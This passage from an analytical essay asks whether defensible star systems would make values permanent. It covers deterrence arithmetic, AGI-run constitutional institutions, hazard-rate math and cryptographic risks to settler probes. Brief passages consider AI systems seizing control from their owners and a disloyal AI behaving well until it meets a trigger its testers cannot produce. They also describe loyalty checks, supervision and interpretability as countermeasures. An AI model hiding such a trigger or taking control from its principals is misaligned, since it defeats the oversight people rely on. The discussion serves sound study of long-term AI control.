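Kleitz's reasons mostly reverse at longer range. Satellites are far from their owners' factories, but the defender of a star system is close to its factories and the attacker is far from home. Visibility helps someone shooting at a satellite on a predictable orbit, but an attacker light-years away sees where targets were years ago, while the defender can watch the attacking fleet brake. The point about attackers tiring less may still hold, because an attacker's self-replicating machines could resupply from comets along the edge of the system. A counterattack on the enemy's home would take years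 to arrive, so it would work as a threat rather than as an immediate defense.

The Space Review also suggests that a higher orbit gives an advantage like that of a hill. An invader from another star would start at the top of that hill but gain little from it. Falling from interstellar space to Earth's distance from the Sun gives an object a speed of about 42 kilometers per second. An invader traveling at a tenth of the speed of light already has about 500,000 times the energy it would gain from that fall.

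### The fear that settlement would bring war

Two critics of space expansion reach nearly the opposite conclusion from MacAskill. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement would make catastrophic war more likely. He focused mostly on the solar system, where, for example, the technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them toward it. In a 2018 article on space colonization and suffering, Phil Torres argued that more distant settlers would diverge into different species with different values, and that no government could police them across such distances. Each would have reason to fear the others and strike first, and Torres doubted that deterrence could hold among so many groups unfamiliar with one another.

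Defense-dominance would weaken the motive for first strikes. If an attack would fail, a frightened owner does better to strengthen its defenses than to attack, and its neighbors can do the same. Torres may still be right that suspicion would persist. A laser that deflects incoming projectiles can also burn a neighbor's habitats, so owners couldn't easily prove that their weapons were defensive. But if Blagden is right, suspicion leads to war only when someone expects to gain by attacking.

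This reply fails if the attacker would be content to destroy its neighbor. It also does little to answer Deudney, because distances within the solar system are short. His argument matters for the initial allocation even if other star systems are secure, because settlement has to start in the solar system, and whoever won a war there could decide who received everything beyond it.

### Threatening to destroy one's own resources

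A defender's threat to ruin its own resources, which MacAskill counts in favor of defense, works only if the attacker believes it and the ruin would be thorough. Suppose the system is worth V to the attacker and conquest costs C. If the defender carries out the threat with probability p and can destroy a share q of the value, attacking pays when

(1 − pq)V > C.

If V is 100 and C is 20, the threat works only if pq is at least 0.8. A defender who was 90 percent likely to carry it out would need to be able to destroy about 89 percent of what the attacker wanted.

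The threat is hard to make credible because carrying it out would hurt the defender. A defender about to lose everything has little reason to hold back, but if the attacker offered to leave it a tenth of its resources, carrying out the threat would mean losing that tenth. The defender could hand the decision to a machine that can't accept such offers. But the defender would have to prove this to rivals light-years away before they launched, and the machine would have to avoid mistakes for as long as the defender hoped to keep the system. A one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each year would make accidental ruin more likely than not within 700,000 years.

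The share q may also be low. A defender can wreck its own machines, habitats and records, which would deter an attacker who wanted them. But an attacker who wants the star and the raw matter could rebuild in decades. Blowing apart a star like the Sun would take tens of millions of years of its entire energy output, unless physics allows a method that takes less energy. The threat is therefore weakest against patient conquerors who care only about resources.

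The threat is useless against an attacker who wants the system destroyed, because carrying it out would achieve the attacker's goal. The defender would have to threaten the attacker's own territory instead, as nuclear powers do. To do that, the defender needs weapons that survive the first strike and a way to tell which of its many neighbors launched the strike.

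## Whether secure territory would make values permanent

Even if nobody can take a star system by force, its owner's values can change. MacAskill therefore cautions that frozen borders would not amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread "without shifts in power or ownership" where defense always wins. He also cares much more about whether values last than about whether any particular ruler does, so secure star systems matter to his wider argument mainly if they help keep values in place.

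### Borders, owners and values

Three things could persist in a settled galaxy: the borders between independent powers, the owners inside those borders, and the values the owners act on. Even if conquest fails, borders can move when owners sell star systems, give them away or merge. Borders would stay fixed only if owners refused all such deals or an enforced treaty banned them.

Borders can also outlast many owners. France covers much the same part of Europe as in 1789, but since then it has had kings, emperors and five republics. A coup, a revolt, a dispute among heirs or a takeover by the owner's own AI systems could likewise change who controls a star system without any ship crossing its border. Immortality would remove the problem of succession, but it might not keep most rulers in power much longer. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg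 suggesting that, without aging, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. An owner who wanted to rule for a billion years would also need soldiers, police and officials who never rebelled. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills all these posts with copies of his own mind.

An owner who keeps their territory can still change their values. They might hear a persuasive argument, or ruling for ten thousand years might change what they want. Trade could also affect how they use their stars. A neighbor who hates suffering might pay them not to create minds that suffer. MacAskill hopes for bargains of this kind between people with different moral views, but a single dictator would have nobody to bargain with.

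Owners who wanted to keep their values would have to protect them deliberately. MacAskill expects people to be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, so a religious zealot could make themselves permanently certain of their faith. Owners could also design successors who share their views. Moral progress might then stop, if it depends on new generations growing up with different opinions.

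Secure borders do little to keep ideas out. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Finnveden and colleagues treat this as a subtle form of foreign intervention, which a world government would end. It would continue in a galaxy divided among many secure owners, because each could still watch and listen to the others.

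### Institutions run by AGI

MacAskill's main answer to revolt and changing values is an institution run by AGI, an idea he takes from *AGI and Lock-in*. Its founders would write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AGI control over the army and police. They would keep copies in many places and periodically reload the original to check whether the working versions had stayed loyal. MacAskill compares reloading the original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

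The founders would store their values as a mind as well as a text, because written rules leave gaps. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology, but a stored mind could consider the details of a new case and judge it.

Keeping the stored data intact is the easy part. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given spot before the next check, and the errors are independent. With three copies, the majority will be wrong at that spot about 3 times in 10,000, and with eleven, about once in two billion. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also need copies in different places, ideally in different star systems.

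An AGI with flawless memory can still change its goals, because it has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might alter what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could reset its AI systems to a tested state whenever a job doesn't require long experience, and have less experienced copies supervise the jobs that do. They also suggest that, for a major decision, it could run many fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their judgments. If the order changes the answer, something other than the original values is affecting the result. A cautious institution could then choose a safe option and keep its systems away from whatever caused the discrepancy.

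An institution cautious enough to avoid every unsettling argument gives up philosophical progress, and if it also avoids every new situation, it gives up technological progress too. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions willing to keep thinking might all end up behaving in similar ways, whatever values they started with. In that case, the first owners' values would last only in territory whose owners refused to examine them.

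Disloyalty is also hard to test for. A disloyal AI system could behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Extra supervision whenever such an input appeared might catch it, or tools for reading the system's internal computations might. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that an institution could store its values than that its AI systems would never drift from them. Even so, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

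The argument by Finnveden and colleagues in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with no serious rivals. Defense-dominance could remove the need for that assumption, because an owner that nobody can conquer needs to be dominant only at home. MacAskill similarly says that a country could lock in its institutions if it kept a stable share of global power. Dominance at home might be cheap. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, an AI guarding one resident around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and Finnveden and colleagues expected computing to become much cheaper.

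### Settlers who can never coordinate again

Settlement could also lock in division without locking in any one set of values, as in the colonization example from *AGI and Lock-in*. The speed of light would limit coordination. If someone radios a fleet a year after it left at 99 percent of the speed of light, the message takes 99 years to catch up, and the reply takes another 99. A ship no faster than the fleet never catches up. Settlers at opposite ends of the Milky Way would wait about 200,000 years for a reply. They could still exchange ideas, but they could hardly negotiate a common law, and if defense had the advantage, nobody could impose one.

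Defense-dominant space settlement would count as lock-in because it would settle whether humanity's descendants could ever again act together. It would do much less to fix what each group valued, so some groups might become kinder over time and others crueler.

The result would be different if every wave of settlers carried the same stored values. Finnveden and colleagues think that separate branches could stay faithful to those values over any distance, and could agree in advance on how to resolve their differences if they met again. Settlement could therefore make either disagreement or uniformity permanent, depending on whether the settlers all took the same values with them.

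### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could come to last a billion years by extending its power in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first secure their power for only 10 years, but use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that medicine might one day extend people's lives faster than they age.

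Whether it works depends on the hazard rate h(t), the chance per unit of time that an arrangement ends, given that it has lasted until time t. The probability of surviving to t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The arrangement has some chance of lasting forever only if the hazard rate, summed over all time, is finite, which requires the rate to fall faster than 1/t in the long run. Suppose one regime has a 10 percent risk of collapse in each of MacAskill's periods, while another starts at 10 percent and halves its risk each period.

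| Periods completed | Years elapsed | Survival if the risk stays at 10% | Survival if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 30 | 10.7 billion | 4% | 81% |

The first regime becomes safer over time because it spreads the same 10 percent risk of failure over longer and longer periods, but its hazard rate falls only about as fast as 1/t, so it is certain to collapse eventually. To reach escape velocity, MacAskill's leaders therefore have to reduce their chance of failure at each step as well as double the time they secure. Still, the first regime would last about 500 million of those 10.7 billion years on average, which may be long enough to matter.

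A risk that never falls is much worse than one that does. If the risk stays at one in a billion per year, a locked-in society has only about one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten billion years. Finnveden and colleagues apply the same reasoning to societies that haven't locked anything in. If such a society has a fixed chance each year of entering some permanent state, it will eventually enter one. People who want to keep the future open therefore also need that chance to fall fast enough.

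### Hacking and persuasion

Millidge's analysis of intergalactic war leaves out hacking and persuasion. He suspects that hacking would favor the defender in the long run, because the mathematics of cryptography has so far strongly favored the defender when the two sides are evenly matched. He leaves out persuasion by assuming a fairly unified civilization that corrects errors everywhere.

The appeal to cryptography now looks weaker. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography now in use online. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there the whole time people relied on it. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of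 2027. But newer designs aren't always safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, though the attack does not affect any system in use.

This doesn't refute Millidge, who is writing about civilizations with nothing left to discover. The NIST standards may prove secure. Settlers could also carry a large store of random numbers, shared with their home system, and use each number only once to encrypt a message. No amount of computing can break that method, though the numbers eventually run out and a thief could copy them. People trust most other methods because attempts to break them have failed, and the announcement shows that a method can withstand such attempts for years and still be weak.

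Such a weakness could be disastrous for a new settlement. The probes MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions, and would need digital signatures to verify that a message came from their owner. A rival who could forge the signature might take the whole system with a radio message. The owner could send a repair, but the probes might be unable to distinguish it from a forgery.

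Identical copies add to the danger. Error correction works when copies fail independently, but identical copies share any flaw in the original. A message that corrupts one can corrupt them all, and an argument that converts one stored mind could convert all its copies. Cybersecurity is Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since a hack might do more damage where power is centralized.

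An owner could protect against both by refusing to listen to the neighbors. That would also block the spread of ideas that MacAskill's caveat depends on. Fear of manipulation could therefore lead owners of secure territory to lock in their values, even if they did not want to at first.

### A contest that might end near the Sun

The argument so far mostly assumes that several rival groups reach the stars. An astrobiologist at Imperial College London, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as JordanStone, argued in November 2025 that one group will probably win before then. In this account, groups compete first for Earth, then for the Sun's energy and finally for the galaxy. JordanStone roughly estimates that the contest for Earth will determine about 70 percent of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30 percent, and the contest for the galaxy almost none. JordanStone still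 expects star systems to be hard to conquer, and in the same post gives the defender an advantage of about 5 to 1, and perhaps as much as 20 to 1.

The case for the Sun rests on how quickly a Dyson swarm could grow. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A company that already mined asteroids could turn them into solar collectors and use the power to mine more. By JordanStone's figures, a rival who noticed four years later would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's collectors. A group that skipped this contest and raced to Alpha Centauri might need lasers to launch its probe and slow it down, and whoever controlled the Sun's energy could block those lasers.

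In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (posting as kokotajlod) questioned the estimate that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. If the machines doubled every month, they could grow from a billion kilograms to the mass of Mercury in about four years. He also doubted that anyone would get a long head start, because everyone with self-replicating industry would already be racing to grow on Earth. Nobody would choose to wait a year, since at one doubling a month, a year's lead would mean about 4,000 times as much industry.

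JordanStone replied that a weaker power could still overtake the leader by moving into space while others concentrated on Earth. Another commenter guessed that growth on Earth alone could produce a winner. A third thought a secret project was implausible because the research effort would have to be larger than the Apollo program.

When growth is fast, even a short delay leaves a power far behind, so rivals have a strong reason to keep up. If they do, several powers reach the stars and MacAskill's argument applies as he wrote it. If they don't, defense-dominance still matters, because the winner's own colonies could become its rivals. Once a colony a thousand light-years away could defend itself, the winner couldn't take it back if its values changed. So the winner would have good reason to lock in the colonists' values before they left, or to send nobody.

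### Delay, early settlement and power grabs

People who start from similar premises give different advice. MacAskill would delay and restrict settlement. He suggests barring any single country or company from harnessing most of the Sun's output, or claiming most of the accessible star systems, this century. Other restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reached 1 percent of Earth's. He also relays Toby Ord's idea that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement.

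MacAskill would also have major new laws expire unless people renewed them. The satellite organization Intelsat began with interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. He admits that groups might spend huge resources competing for influence each time a law came up for renewal.

Millidge stresses settling early, because latecomers will find it hard to take inhabited territory. He is thinking mostly of competition with aliens and MacAskill of competition among humans, so both could be right. Humanity would lose very little by waiting a century, compared with the billions of years available for settlement, but a group that waited while its rivals left could lose nearly everything. Delay therefore makes sense only if all the serious competitors are bound to wait. The threat from aliens gives little reason to hurry. As Wiblin points out, nobody has destroyed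 Earth in the past billion years, so an attack in the next thousand is very unlikely.

JordanStone would concentrate on preventing a power grab in the solar system by influencing the rules for asteroid mining, space-based solar power and self-replicating machines while those industries are young. But JordanStone also fears a galaxy of independent civilizations, since some would almost certainly create digital minds that live in torment. Preventing a power grab could lead to such a galaxy unless the rivals agreed on common rules before leaving the solar system. Reaching that agreement would take time, so in practice JordanStone's position is close to MacAskill's.

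Wiblin asks whether it would be good if Earth's descendants owned the galaxy. He answers that it depends on whether they would be better than whoever might come along later, which depends on their wisdom, moral values and ability to avoid tyranny. If they would be worse, Millidge's advice to settle early would be a mistake, and the defensive advantage would make that mistake very hard to undo.
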